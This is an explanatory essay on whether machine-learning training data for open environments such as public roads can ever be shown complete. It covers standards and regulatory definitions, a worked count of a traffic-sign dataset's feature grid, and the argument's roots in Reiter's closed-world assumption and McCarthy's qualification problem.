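# The open-world argument that training data can never be proven complete

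## What does it mean for training data to be complete?

The open-world argument about the safety of machine-learning systems is that nobody can prove a system's training data complete if the system has to work in an open environment. An open environment is a setting, such as a public road, whose possible conditions nobody can list in advance. A condition is any feature of a situation, or combination of features, that can change how the system should behave or how well it performs, such as fog, a stop sign half hidden by a hedge, or the two together. The number of such conditions has no known limit and every dataset is finite, so, according to the argument, some conditions will always be missing from the data.

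This worry matters in practice because European aviation guidance, an international specification for road vehicles and the European Union's AI Act all call for "complete" data. The word has a different meaning in each.

### Why training data counts as safety evidence

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters. In supervised learning, a common way of training models to recognise objects, developers give a learning algorithm many inputs paired with the right answers, such as road photographs in which people have drawn a box around each sign and named it. The algorithm compares the model's output with the right answer, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats. Developers then usually freeze the parameters and run the model on unlabelled images. The model is useful only if it behaves correctly on inputs that were not in the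 training data, which is called generalisation.

In conventional safety engineering, engineers write a specification of what the software must do in each case, programmers write code to match, and reviewers trace the code back to the requirements. A stop-sign detector has no such specification, because nobody can write down, in terms of pixel values, what a stop sign looks like at every distance, angle and level of light. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) says in its guidance on machine learning that it is impossible to codify all the backgrounds an image might have. The labelled examples take the place of the specification. If they include no signs at night, nothing in the development process specifies how the model should handle them.

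This is how data becomes part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a document from the British standards body BSI, works through the example of a camera-based traffic-sign detector. Analysts of the whole vehicle first decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are tolerable. From that they calculate that the detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the video frames in which one stands within 80 metres. This requirement and limits on false and misplaced detections are then converted into a minimum score of 0.90 on a combined accuracy measure, which the model must reach across a stated range of weather, light and sign damage. The score and the range determine the requirements on the data, so if data is missing,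 part of the argument that the car will stop is unsupported.

Developers make such an argument only for a stated operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which they designed the system to operate, such as places, weather, speeds and times of day. That domain can still contain triggering conditions, which set off a weakness in the system and can lead to hazardous behaviour. Low sun behind a stop sign is a triggering condition if the glare makes the detector miss the sign and the car drives on. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safety measures, including risk from conditions nobody has identified.

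In the low-sun case, the camera and the computer both work as built, and the standards for road vehicles treat such cases separately from malfunctions. ISO 26262 covers risks from malfunctions, such as a failed chip or a software fault. ISO 21448 covers risks from functions that work as built but are not good enough for the situation. ISO/PAS 8800, published as ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), adapts and extends both for AI components in vehicles. According to its introduction, AI has too many applications and the technology moves too fast for the standard to set detailed requirements that would bring residual risk to an acceptably low level. It instead offers principles that each project uses to build its own argument, so it gives no general answer to how much data is enough.

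### The definitions in use

ISO/PAS 8800 lists completeness as one of several dataset properties, alongside accuracy, representativeness and independence. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the chip company Qualcomm, paraphrases it as meaning that the developer has filled in all required data elements, and that these cover the defined input space, safety-critical scenarios and plausible perturbations of the data. Its examples of incomplete data are a set with few images of obstacles close to the car, and a set with no night scenes for a car meant to drive at night. An engineer could find both gaps by comparing the data with the stated domain. But the paraphrase also requires coverage of safety-critical scenarios in general, and unlike the defined input space, that class has no boundaries until somebody sets them.

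Hawkins, applying the same standard, defines data completeness narrowly. It concerns how well the data reflect the robustness requirements, and in particular whether the samples for every class of sign include all the identified features of concern. Because only identified features count, a feature that nobody thought of cannot make a dataset incomplete under this definition.

In the glossary of Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024), EASA defines a dataset as complete if it "sufficiently" covers the entire space of the ODD for the intended application. The applicant's own data quality requirements determine what is sufficient. EASA separates completeness from representativeness, which means that the distribution of the data's key characteristics resembles the distribution in actual use. A dataset can have one property without the other. If heavy fog occurs in one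 runway approach out of a thousand, a dataset with one foggy approach in a thousand is representative in that respect, but may well have too little fog to be complete. A dataset with as much fog as clear air could be complete but badly unrepresentative.

To apply this definition, the applicant defines the parameters of the ODD, sets data quality requirements (including completeness), collects data to meet them, and then verifies the result. One verification method EASA suggests is to divide the input space into multi-dimensional boxes. Each operating parameter, such as altitude or image brightness, is an axis, which the applicant cuts into intervals as fine as the application needs. The applicant then counts the data points in each box and treats any empty box as a gap in the data.

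EASA acknowledges that major difficulties remain, including getting reliable information on how the relevant phenomena are distributed in the ODD. It expects assessments to be made case by case, with several methods and, in most cases, a good deal of expert judgement. It also expected better tools from a research project it had commissioned. In *MLEAP*, the project's final report of May 2024, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues reviewed more than 80 references and tested the most promising methods on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, spotting damage on aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft. They identified more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, but no method they tested could isolate even a subset of them. The methods helped to structure an assessment, but their results stayed "fuzzy" and needed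 rigorous expert analysis. Two years later, *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) still described the way to demonstrate the necessary level of completeness as undetermined. EASA (2026) has opened a draft successor to Issue 02 for comment until 12 August.

Judgement is also needed earlier, when somebody decides which parameters the ODD has, and this decision matters more for the open-world argument. EASA expects subject-matter experts to review whether the parameters, their ranges and their dependencies are correct and complete. The data is therefore checked for completeness against the parameters, and the parameters against reality, but only the check of the data has a counting procedure.

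### The AI Act, before and after

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act required the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", without qualification. High-risk systems include safety components of regulated products and systems for listed uses such as recruitment or law enforcement. Critics soon objected, including Fiazza, who argued that nobody knew how to meet this requirement, least of all in medical robotics, where a dataset would have to account for rare events, anatomical variants and rare diseases.

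Liza argued in a 2022 workshop paper, *Challenges of Enforcing Regulations in Artificial Intelligence Act*, that nobody can evaluate whether a dataset is complete because nobody can say how much data is required. No existing theory of deep learning predicts how much data a model needs to generalise to real-world inputs, so developers choose dataset sizes by rules of thumb and trial and error. The paper supports this premise well, but the conclusion does not follow for every meaning of "complete". It applies when "complete" means "enough data for the model to perform well", but not when it means that the data covers a set of conditions. An inspector can check that a dataset contains night scenes without knowing how many a network needs. Fiazza's remark about rare diseases is much closer to the open-world argument.

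The legislators softened the text. In the version in force, consolidated at 27 July 2026 and reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible" and "in view of the intended purpose". Providers must also identify relevant data gaps that prevent compliance with the Act and work out how to address them. As far as the intended purpose requires, they must account for the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will operate.

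These changes considerably weaken the objection that the law demands the impossible. Under the 2021 wording, a sound proof that data can never be complete would have meant that no provider could comply. On a natural reading of the present wording, a provider who does everything possible but still falls short of completeness has not broken the rule. A provider who could have collected night scenes for a night-time system but didn't has probably broken it. The new wording still doesn't set a fixed standard for completeness, because an intended purpose is less precise than a list of parameters. For example, the purpose "driving on public roads" covers everything that happens on public roads.

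The technical standards meant to supply the detail are late. The recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, cite this delay as one reason why compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The obligations for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). The earlier date for stand-alone systems was 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. As of December 2026, the duty to have data as complete as possible is law but does not yet bind anyone.

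### Counting the cells of a traffic-sign dataset

Hawkins's traffic-sign detector is an example of what even a modest completeness requirement involves. It has to stay accurate across six features of the operating environment, each with three or four levels.

| Feature | Levels | Number of levels |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Glare angle | none, 0, 30, 60 | 4 |
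| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark | 3 |
| Obscuration | none, 10%, 50% | 3 |
| Damage | none, minor, severe | 3 |

The completeness requirement is that developers obtain samples for each "viable combination" of these features. Before anyone removes the combinations that are not viable, their number is the product of the levels:

4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728.

The images show 43 classes of traffic sign, and Hawkins's definition of completeness calls for the features to be present for all classes. On a strict reading, this gives a grid of 43 × 1,728 = 74,304 cells, which is more than the roughly 52,000 images in the dataset.

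So there are roughly 0.7 images per cell. The developers also set aside a fifth of the images in each class for internal testing, which leaves at most 41,600 for everything else, or 0.56 per cell. Even if all 52,000 images were spread evenly, more than 22,000 cells, or 30% of the grid, would have to be removed as non-viable before each remaining cell could have one image. Hawkins does not list the non-viable combinations, and they can be hard to identify. For example, glare can occur in the dark because of oncoming headlights. Photographs taken on ordinary drives are also concentrated in the cells for fair weather and undamaged signs.

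The requirement can also be read more loosely, so that the data must show each combination of features with at least one sign. There are at most 1,728 such combinations, and 52,000 images come to about 30 for each. The size of the task therefore depends heavily on how one reads a single sentence of the requirements.

In Hawkins's use case, the developers closed gaps in the data in two ways. Some classes of wildlife warning sign had too few images, so the developers merged them into one class. They did this to meet a separate requirement that the classes be balanced, but it also shrank the grid by up to 1,728 cells for each class eliminated. Merging closed the gap without new photographs, but the detector can no longer distinguish between those signs. There were also too few images with high levels of rain, so the developers added synthetic samples, using simple mathematical models for fog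 and generative AI for glare and rain. They checked a random selection of the generated images for relevance and accuracy.

Synthetic data is a reasonable way to fill gaps, and EASA's guidance also allows it, but using it means having to show that the generator is realistic. A cell full of artificial rain is good evidence about real rain only to the extent that the generator's rain resembles it. If the generator leaves out the spray from lorries, the dataset lacks it too, and counting cells won't reveal the omission.

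The shortfall Hawkins reports is in one level of a single feature, not in a combination of features. A dataset can contain many images of heavy rain and many of badly damaged signs, but none of a badly damaged sign in heavy rain. For the separate dataset used to verify the finished model, the developers did ask domain experts which combinations human drivers or earlier automated vehicles find hard, and they added images of these, such as obscured signs in fog and low light. This is a reasonable use of a limited budget, but it covers only the combinations the experts thought of. Hawkins presents the six features as a simplified list and the whole exercise as one pass through a process that real developers would repeat many times, so none of this is a criticism of the work.

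### Complete relative to a list, complete relative to the world

If the developers continue until every viable cell holds enough good images, the dataset is complete relative to a list, meaning the data represent every condition on a written list. An auditor can check this by counting the entries that the data cover and comparing that count with the known length of the list.

The list does not include snowfall, so a photograph of a stop sign in falling snow would be recorded as "no rain, no fog" and fall in a cell that the auditor has already ticked. EASA calls such a case a "novelty", meaning a data point that lies within the ODD according to the existing parameters but would have fallen outside it had the developers described the ODD properly with at least one new parameter. According to EASA, novelties arise mostly because the developers have not characterised the ODD well enough. The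 remedy is to analyse the case and, where appropriate, extend the ODD. Adding snow with four levels would raise the number of combinations from 1,728 to 6,912 and the strict grid from 74,304 cells to 297,216, and nearly all of the new cells would be empty. The list would still omit other features, such as a film of dirt on the camera lens.

A dataset is complete relative to the world when it includes every condition that matters for safety in real operation, whether or not anybody has listed that condition. An auditor can count the conditions the data cover but can't calculate what fraction of all relevant conditions they represent, because the total is unknown. EASA defines completeness as coverage of the entire ODD, which could mean completeness relative to a list or to the world, depending on whether anyone can specify an ODD fully.

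Defenders of the open-world argument can accept all of Hawkins's procedure, including that engineers can establish completeness relative to a list. Their objection is to anyone writing a safety case who concludes from a full grid that the data cover whatever the vehicle will meet, because they think no one can establish completeness relative to the world.

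## How does the open-world argument run?

In the engineering literature, the case against completeness relative to the world tends to take up a paragraph or two of a longer discussion of safety. Written out in full, it has four premises:

1. An open environment contains unboundedly many conditions that matter for safety.
2. Every dataset is finite.
3. A dataset is complete relative to the world only if it represents every condition that matters for safety.
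4. Nobody may assume that a system performs well under conditions that its data do not represent.

Therefore, nobody can show that the data for an open environment are complete, so a safety case cannot rest on a claim that they are.

The premise about performance explains why a gap in the data would matter, but plays no part in showing that the gap exists. If a stop-sign detector worked perfectly in snow without being trained on any snow scenes, their absence from the dataset would endanger no one. In a sense, developers used to take good performance for granted. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), they trained models on the assumption that all future inputs would come from the same distribution as the training data, but many autonomous systems encounter data unlike any they were trained on.

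The premise concerns what a safety case may take for granted, and does not imply that the system will fail. How well networks generalise is an empirical question. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, a paper from the German engineering company Bosch, accept that a neural network may be right about an image unlike any it has seen, but a steady supply of such images makes mistakes more likely. Even a mistake can be harmless. For example, if the network mistakes an unfamiliar sign for a different one, and both require the car to stop, the car still stops.

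### Incomplete, or impossible to prove complete?

Saying that nobody can prove a finite dataset complete is a weaker claim than saying that every finite dataset is incomplete. Suppose someone has drawn marbles of twelve colours from a bag too deep to empty. Some colours must still be missing if the bag holds infinitely many. But if nobody knows how many colours it holds, those twelve may be all of them, though further draws will never prove it.

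The argument therefore depends on what "unboundedly many" means. If it means infinitely many, and each example in the data represents only a finite number of conditions, then every dataset is logically bound to be incomplete. If it means only that nobody knows a limit, a dataset might be complete by luck. This is somewhat plausible, because recordings from real roads contain a great deal that nobody listed. Abrecht and colleagues suggest recording in varied real situations, as well as on test tracks, so that the data include random low-level details that no specification mentions. For example, a fleet that films through a wet winter will record lorry spray and the effects of dirty lenses even if nobody specified them. The data may then cover more of the world than the list does, but an auditor can't tell how much more.

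Testing doesn't solve the problem either. In *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts*, another paper from Bosch, Poddey, Brade and colleagues (2019) describe what they call a "misleading argument". Developers have to work from a simplified model of the world, and they usually derive their tests from the same model. If the model leaves out snow, both the training data and the tests lack snow. The system passes, which looks like evidence that the data were sufficient. A single snowy day can reveal the gap, but no score on tests derived from the same model can prove that the data are complete.

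The premises support the weaker conclusion on either reading, and the argument requires only that conclusion because the burden of proof in a safety case is on the developer. The stronger conclusion requires a literally infinite number of conditions, which not everyone who makes the argument asserts.

### What its proponents claim

Abrecht and colleagues list "insufficient coverage of the open-world ODD" among fourteen safety concerns about the neural networks that automated cars use for perception. They reason that the variability of the road is "practically infinite", while developers can sample only a finite amount of data. Some objects will appear so rarely in the sample that a detector may never recognise them as accurately as common ones. Rare events can also matter as much for safety as frequent ones if they are severe enough. The sample may misrepresent how often things occur and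 miss parts of the ODD altogether, so "there will always be a gap between the sampled data and the ODD".

"Practically infinite" is not quite enough to support the stronger conclusion that training data can never be proven complete. A practically infinite number is finite but exceeds anybody's budget, so it shows only that no dataset anybody can afford will be complete. The difference may not matter to an engineer, but it matters for a proof, because a number that is hopelessly large under one way of counting can be manageable under another.

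The Bosch engineers want developers to analyse the gap, reduce it, watch for unknown conditions once the cars are on the road, and argue that whatever remains adds little enough to the residual risk. They don't infer that automated cars cannot be safe. They also regard the open world as a concern for every component of an automated vehicle, including those that don't use machine learning. This seems right, since programmers writing rules by hand for an open road would also leave conditions out of their rules.

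In the 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving cars for about 30 years, writes that there are "for practical purposes, an infinite number of edge cases". An edge case here is anything missing from or under-represented in the training data, however common it is in the world. For example, high-visibility vests are an edge case for a system whose developers avoided roadworks when they collected data.

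This definition makes part of the claim true by stipulation, because an edge case stops being one once developers have collected enough examples of it. The substantive part is that developers will never run out of edge cases. Koopman supports this with the industry's experience. Companies started with the theory that enough driving would eventually capture every edge case, and realised after spending a few tens of billions of dollars that there were too many. In the slides for the 2026 talk *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, Koopman writes that there are "Too many to train on them all". The experience is decent evidence that there are more edge cases than some very large budgets can cover, but not that there are infinitely many. Koopman's position doesn't require infinitely many, because the essay treats the relevant safety question as whether people can live with the risk from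 the edge cases that developers have not caught.

Poddey and colleagues go further, saying that an open context has "infinitely many characteristics, possible interactions and effects", which nobody can express completely in formal terms. They offer this as a description and do not derive it. It also combines two claims, that the characteristics are infinite and that they cannot be fully described. The first does not imply the second, because there are infinitely many even numbers and "every multiple of two" describes them all. A finite description would also be enough for infinitely many road conditions if they followed a similar rule, but nobody has one.

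### Why there might be unboundedly many conditions

Proponents have four different reasons for thinking that relevant conditions are unbounded, and these reasons do not all lead to the same kind of number.

The most familiar reason is that combinations of ordinary features multiply. In *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues modelled a single scene in which a child crosses a junction in front of an approaching car. Ten features, such as the time of day, fog and the state of the road surface, gave 11,520 combinations. A rule that wet and icy roads always reflect light reduced this to 9,216. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, so ten features with four levels each have about a million combinations, and twenty have about a trillion.

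These numbers are finite as long as the list of features is finite, and an engineer may not need every full combination. Gladisch and colleagues borrowed a technique from software testing in which every pair of feature values has to appear together somewhere in the test set. Each test covers many pairs, so 21 tests were enough for all 321 pairs in the scene with the child. Covering all the triples took 73 tests, and covering all the groups of four took 210. The tests have to be well chosen, because 21 random ones typically missed 28 or 29 of those pairs. Training may also take many images for each combination, while a test set might need only one. Still, *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement* (2021) proves that, in general, the number of tests needed to cover pairs or triples grows only as a polynomial in the number of features.

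Whether testing pairs or triples is enough depends on how many features must combine to cause a failure. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) cites studies in which combinations of two to four inputs exposed more than 90% of software failures, but warns that a fault can depend on more inputs than the testers chose to combine. *Analysing experimental results obtained when applying search* (2021) examines tests on two automatic emergency braking systems, where critical scenarios became highly probable only when at least four parameters interacted. A test set that covered only pairs could easily miss those scenarios. Counting combinations therefore shows at most that there are too many to collect, and only if failures depend on many features at once.

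Another ground is that new things enter the world. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of the electric scooter, which nobody foresaw and many detection datasets lack. A detector trained on those datasets would generally classify the rider as a pedestrian, giving the car's planning software the wrong information about the rider. Researchers had to fill the gap afterwards. *Detection of E-scooter Riders in Naturalistic Scenes* (2021) introduced a new dataset and a classifier that told riders from pedestrians with precision and recall above 0.9, meaning that over 90% of the riders it reported were real and it found over 90% of those present. It had difficulty with distant riders facing away from the camera, because their scooters were hard to see. *E-Scooter Rider Detection and Classification in Dense Urban Environments* (2022) still described existing work on detecting such riders as limited,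 and added a benchmark for partly hidden ones.

Because of new inventions, any claim of completeness holds only as of a given date, though inventions don't make the number of conditions infinite, at least not within the service life of one car. A dataset could be complete on the day of release and incomplete a year later. Nobody could have photographed electric scooters, on any budget, before someone had built one.

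Context can also change the meaning of familiar objects. Koopman compares two scenes, each with a stop sign on a pole and a person with a hand on the pole. In one, the pole is fixed in the ground and the person is a pedestrian, so the car should stop, let the pedestrian cross, and go. In the other, a construction worker is holding the pole, and the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any good dataset contains people, poles and stop signs, but the right behaviour depends on whether the pole is fixed or held. The clues include a high-visibility vest, roadworks that may be out of sight round a corner, and whether the base of the pole touches the road.

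Unlike the engineers in the scene with the child, who knew the ten features but had too many ways of combining them, the developers here may not know that "fixed or held" is a feature until a car drives off too early. Koopman adds the examples of a stop sign printed on a student's T-shirt and a sign folded back against the side of a school bus. Local knowledge also matters, such as which streets students dash across just before classes start. These examples don't prove that the number of relevant clues is infinite, but nobody has a procedure for finding them all.

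The remaining reason is that there is no natural finest level of description. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) is about testing systems that detect obstacles in front of trains, but it illustrates the difficulty with cats. A cat can be spotted, striped, plain, black or dark grey, and each subdivision produces more classes. Wiesbrock asks, "How far should we go?" and answers by adapting a rule from conventional testing, the uniformity hypothesis. Under the adapted rule, subdivision continues until the system is likely to fail equally often on all samples from the same class.

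That is a sensible stopping rule, but it's hard to follow. If the detector missed 2% of signs at the lighter end of the traffic-sign dataset's "high rain" class and 30% at the heavier end, the class would need splitting, but the developers would learn this only from enough data at both ends. The rule also depends on a particular system's failure rate, so a division that is fine enough for one network may be too coarse for its successor. Wiesbrock concedes that working out such a subdivision systematically is hardly possible with realistic resources, and recommends making the model as fine as one can.

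This is the only one of the four grounds that readily gives a true infinity, because rain, distance and the angle of the sun vary continuously. A digital camera, however, can produce only a finite number of different images. With a million pixels, each with three colour values from 0 to 255, that number is 256 to the power of 3,000,000, which has more than seven million digits.

### A finite grid that covers infinitely many conditions

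Continuity is also the easiest kind of infinity to deal with. The argument relies on the unstated premise that a finite number of examples cannot support any guarantee about an infinite number of conditions. This premise has a simple mathematical counterexample.

Suppose that d numbers describe everything relevant about a situation, such as the distance to the sign, the thickness of the fog and the angle of the sun, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The possible situations then fill a d-dimensional cube, which contains infinitely many points. Suppose also that the model's error changes no faster than a known rate L. If two situations differ by at most r in each of the d numbers, the model's errors on them differ by at most L × r.

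Cutting each axis into p equal intervals divides the cube into pᵈ small cubes with sides of length 1/p. If there is a data point at the centre of each small cube and the model makes no error at any of these points, the error is nowhere greater than L/(2p), because every situation lies within 1/(2p) of some centre along every axis. Setting p = L/(2e), rounded up if necessary, keeps the error within a tolerance e and gives a grid of about (L/2e)ᵈ points.

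With L = 1 and e = 0.05, p is 10. Six features then require 10⁶ points, which is feasible, but 100 features require an infeasible 10¹⁰⁰. The roughly 52,000 images in the traffic-sign dataset would be enough for at most four features at this resolution.

No arrangement of fewer points gives the same guarantee. Nesterov (2012), in *Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization*, proves a lower bound of this form for finding a function's minimum, and the reasoning carries over to errors. Suppose an adversary reports zero error at every test point. With fewer than pᵈ tests, at least one small cube contains no test point, and the adversary can hide an error of L/(2p) at its centre without contradicting any earlier answer. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, cite the same exponential growth as one reason why driving, with its many kinds of weather, road and road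 user, is hard. They treat the rarity of dangerous events as a separate difficulty.

This environment has infinitely many conditions, yet a finite dataset gives a guarantee that holds everywhere, so infinity alone does not establish the argument's conclusion. If each data point represents its whole neighbourhood, the grid is complete. If each represents only itself, the grid is incomplete, but we can still assume good performance under the unrepresented conditions because the calculation has just established it.

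### What the grid requires and a road does not supply

The guarantee depends on knowing the dimensions of the cube. Suppose the developers listed six features and overlooked a seventh, dirt on the camera lens, and that the lens was perfectly clean in all 1,000,000 images. Along the overlooked axis, the dirtiest lens is 1 away from the nearest data point, although the developers believe that every situation is within 0.05 of one. The bound on the error there loosens from 0.05 to 1. If 1 is also the largest possible error, the bound guarantees nothing, and the developers can't discover the problem from the million images. Adding images that vary only the six known features wouldn't help.

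Scooters and hand-held stop signs cause problems this way. Koopman distinguishes a damp road, which falls between the dry and wet roads in the training data, from a frozen or flooded one, which lies far outside both. A grid can cover the damp road if the rate of change is known. It cannot cover the flooded road if the developers' cube has no axis for flooding, or has one that is too short to include it.

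The guarantee also depends on L, which cannot be determined from the data. Even if the error is zero at all million points, L could have any value, because the error could rise steeply and fall again between two neighbouring points. If L is 10 instead of 1, the same six-feature grid guarantees only that the error is at most 0.5, and getting back to 0.05 takes 10¹² points. L may be high for neural networks, which Abrecht and colleagues describe as brittle because changes that don't affect the meaning of a scene can change the output a great deal. In one of their examples, a network detected a monkey as a person after somebody pasted a guitar over it.

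Engineers can calculate limits on how fast a network's output changes because they have all its parameters, although these limits may be too loose to be useful. But the error is the difference between the output and the right answer, which depends on the world. The right answer for the stop sign on a pole changes abruptly when a worker lifts the pole off the ground, so the error has no maximum rate of change. Developers can avoid this by making "fixed or held" a separate feature, but they must first think of it, which brings back the problem of unknown dimensions.

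Size is a less fundamental obstacle. A grid of 10¹⁰⁰ points is out of reach even when all 100 features and the value of L are known, but a further assumption about how the system fails can bring the required dataset down to an ordinary size. If every failure came from some pair of feature values, developers would only have to cover the pairs. By the formula in *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement*, that would take at most 495,000 tests for 100 features with ten levels each.

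The argument is therefore stronger if its first premise is that nobody knows all the features of an open environment that matter for safety, or how sharply a system's performance changes with the features they do know. This is a more modest claim than one about infinity and much easier to defend. It supports the conclusion that nobody can show a dataset to be complete, though not that every dataset is incomplete. Critics could answer the argument by establishing which features matter and limiting how sharply performance can change with them, however many conditions there are.

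## Where did the argument come from in logic and early AI?

The problem of not knowing which features matter is older than modern machine learning. In the 1970s, researchers who wanted computers to reason about everyday life tried to express what people know in sentences of logic. Their lists of facts and conditions were never complete, so they looked for rules of reasoning that would work with incomplete lists.

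### No entry, so no flight

Suppose a database of direct flights lists Toronto to Vancouver, Vancouver to Toronto, and Toronto to Paris. A customer asks whether there is a direct flight from Vancouver to Toulouse. Reiter's *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977) distinguished two ways of answering. Under the open-world assumption, a program may conclude only what follows from the entries, so it cannot answer yes or no. Under the closed-world assumption, it treats any fact it cannot prove from the database as false, so it answers no.

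The closed-world assumption lets a database leave out negative facts, such as which cities have no direct flight between them. Four cities have 12 possible routes, and recording the missing flights would take nine more entries. A thousand airports have 999,000 possible routes, most of them without a direct flight. Reiter noted that negative facts generally far outnumber positive ones, and that recording them all may be unfeasible.

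The inference is sound only if the list is complete. In Reiter's words, it presumes "total knowledge about the domain being represented". An airline can guarantee a complete timetable of its own flights because it decides which flights to run. A travel agent whose database covers only some airlines cannot safely draw the same conclusion, even if the database contains the same entries as the airline's. The entries don't show whether the list is complete, because that depends on how somebody compiled it. Reiter thought the assumption was warranted in most applications. That is plausible for timetables and other records that an organisation controls, but less so for the conditions on a public road, which no organisation controls.

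New facts can also overturn a closed-world conclusion. In ordinary deduction, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added. Logicians call this property monotonicity, and closed-world reasoning lacks it. If someone adds a flight from Vancouver to Toulouse to the database, the program has to withdraw its earlier answer, even though the new entry contradicts none of the three old ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) calls such reasoning defeasible, meaning that the reasoner can retract a conclusion after learning more. If developers conclude that their data are complete because they know of no gap, their conclusion may be reasonable, but it is defeasible in the same way and therefore not proven.

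### The potato in the tailpipe

In *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1977), one of the founders of AI, described a kind of list that nobody could finish. A program that reasons about crossing rivers needs a rule about boats, such as that people who board a boat and propel it to another point on the shore will end up there. This rule is too rigid to be true, because the boat may leak or have no oars. Adding those exceptions doesn't complete the rule, because a critic can always demand another, such as McCarthy's example that no passing hawk may drop dung into the exhaust stack of a diesel boat.

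Nobody can list every condition that an ordinary action needs in order to succeed, which McCarthy called the qualification problem. His 1980 paper *Circumscription* gives the example of a rowboat, which needs oars and rowlocks that are present, are unbroken and fit each other. Each added condition makes the rule for using the boat harder to apply, and people can still think of more.

The best-known example of the qualification problem is a potato in the tailpipe of a car, which Thielscher's *The Qualification Problem* traces to McCarthy. A blocked tailpipe stops the engine from starting, but drivers don't check for potatoes. Even a driver who did check could not be certain, because someone might block the pipe while the driver was walking round to the door. Thielscher connects the problem with open environments. The early robot Shakey had planned how to push simple blocks around, but its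 surroundings excluded unexpected disturbances. The problem arose when researchers tried to extend this success to the real world.

Developers of a stop-sign detector are in a similar position. They want to rely on the rule that the detector finds any stop sign within 80 metres, and each condition they decide to photograph, such as fog or glare, is a qualification to that rule that somebody thought of. McCarthy's problem includes both the difficulty of listing the conditions and the difficulty of checking them before each action. The open-world argument about training data depends only on the difficulty of listing them.

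### Assuming that nothing else is wrong

McCarthy illustrated the problem with a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river. The boat holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Someone suggests walking to a bridge upstream. When told there is no bridge, the person proposes a helicopter and then a winged horse, and finally objects to the official solution because the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it. None of these ideas contradicts the puzzle as stated. McCarthy looked for a general form of reasoning that would set them all aside, as people ordinarily do, without ruling them out one by one.

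McCarthy proposed circumscription, in which a reasoner assumes that nothing has a certain property unless the known facts imply that it does. For example, if the known facts do not imply that anything prevents the boat from crossing, the reasoner assumes that nothing does.

In symbols, let A(P) stand for the known facts about a property P, and let A(Φ) be the same statements with another property Φ in place of P. Circumscription adds the following assumption for every Φ:

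A(Φ) ∧ ∀x(Φ(x) → P(x)) → ∀x(P(x) → Φ(x))

In words, if Φ fits all the facts stated about P, and everything with Φ has P, then everything with P has Φ. McCarthy's example used toy blocks, but the same reasoning applies to a road. Let P be "is a triggering condition", and suppose the known facts are that glare, fog and snow are triggering conditions. Let Φ be "is glare, fog or snow". Φ fits the facts, and the facts state that everything with Φ has P, so glare, fog and snow are the only triggering conditions. If someone adds the fact that lorry spray is one too, Φ no longer fits the facts and the conclusion no longer follows.

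The reasoner reached a conclusion about every triggering condition without checking whether the list of three was complete. The formula allowed this by adding an assumption that neither logic nor any observation of the road supplies. The deduction shows only that, if the known facts include all the relevant ones, there are no other triggering conditions. McCarthy called such conclusions conjectures, and acknowledged in 1977 that nobody had studied when it is plausible to make them. In the 1980 paper, a program plans to move a block on the assumption that its facts include everything that could prevent the move. McCarthy wrote that whether this assumption is true depends on how good the program was at finding the relevant facts. Similarly, an assessor could reasonably ask developers how hard they looked for other triggering conditions.

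Circumscription also handles some facts that lead the simpler closed-world rule to a contradiction. Suppose an entry records that a flight goes to either Paris or Rome, but not which. A program can't prove either destination, so under the closed-world rule it concludes that the flight goes to neither, which contradicts the entry. Circumscription leads to the more sensible conclusion that the flight goes to one of the two cities and nowhere else. Reiter showed that the closed-world rule can't cause such contradictions in a large class of databases whose entries never offer alternatives like these.

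*Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (McCarthy, 1984) mainly works by assuming that as little as possible is abnormal. A car starts when the driver turns the key unless something is abnormal, so a driver who knows of nothing abnormal expects it to start. Lifschitz found a serious flaw in this simple version in 1987, as Thielscher explains. Suppose a robot glues a block to a table and then tries to lift the block. We expect the gluing to work and the lifting to fail, which involves one abnormality, a block that cannot be moved. But another story also involves only one abnormality. In that story, the block was mysteriously immovable at the start, so the robot could not glue it, and it became movable later. Minimising abnormality gives no reason to prefer the first story. Thielscher's solution is to assume away only those abnormalities that have no known cause.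 By the same reasoning, developers may assume that a camera lens is clean on a dry day, but not after an hour behind a lorry in the rain.

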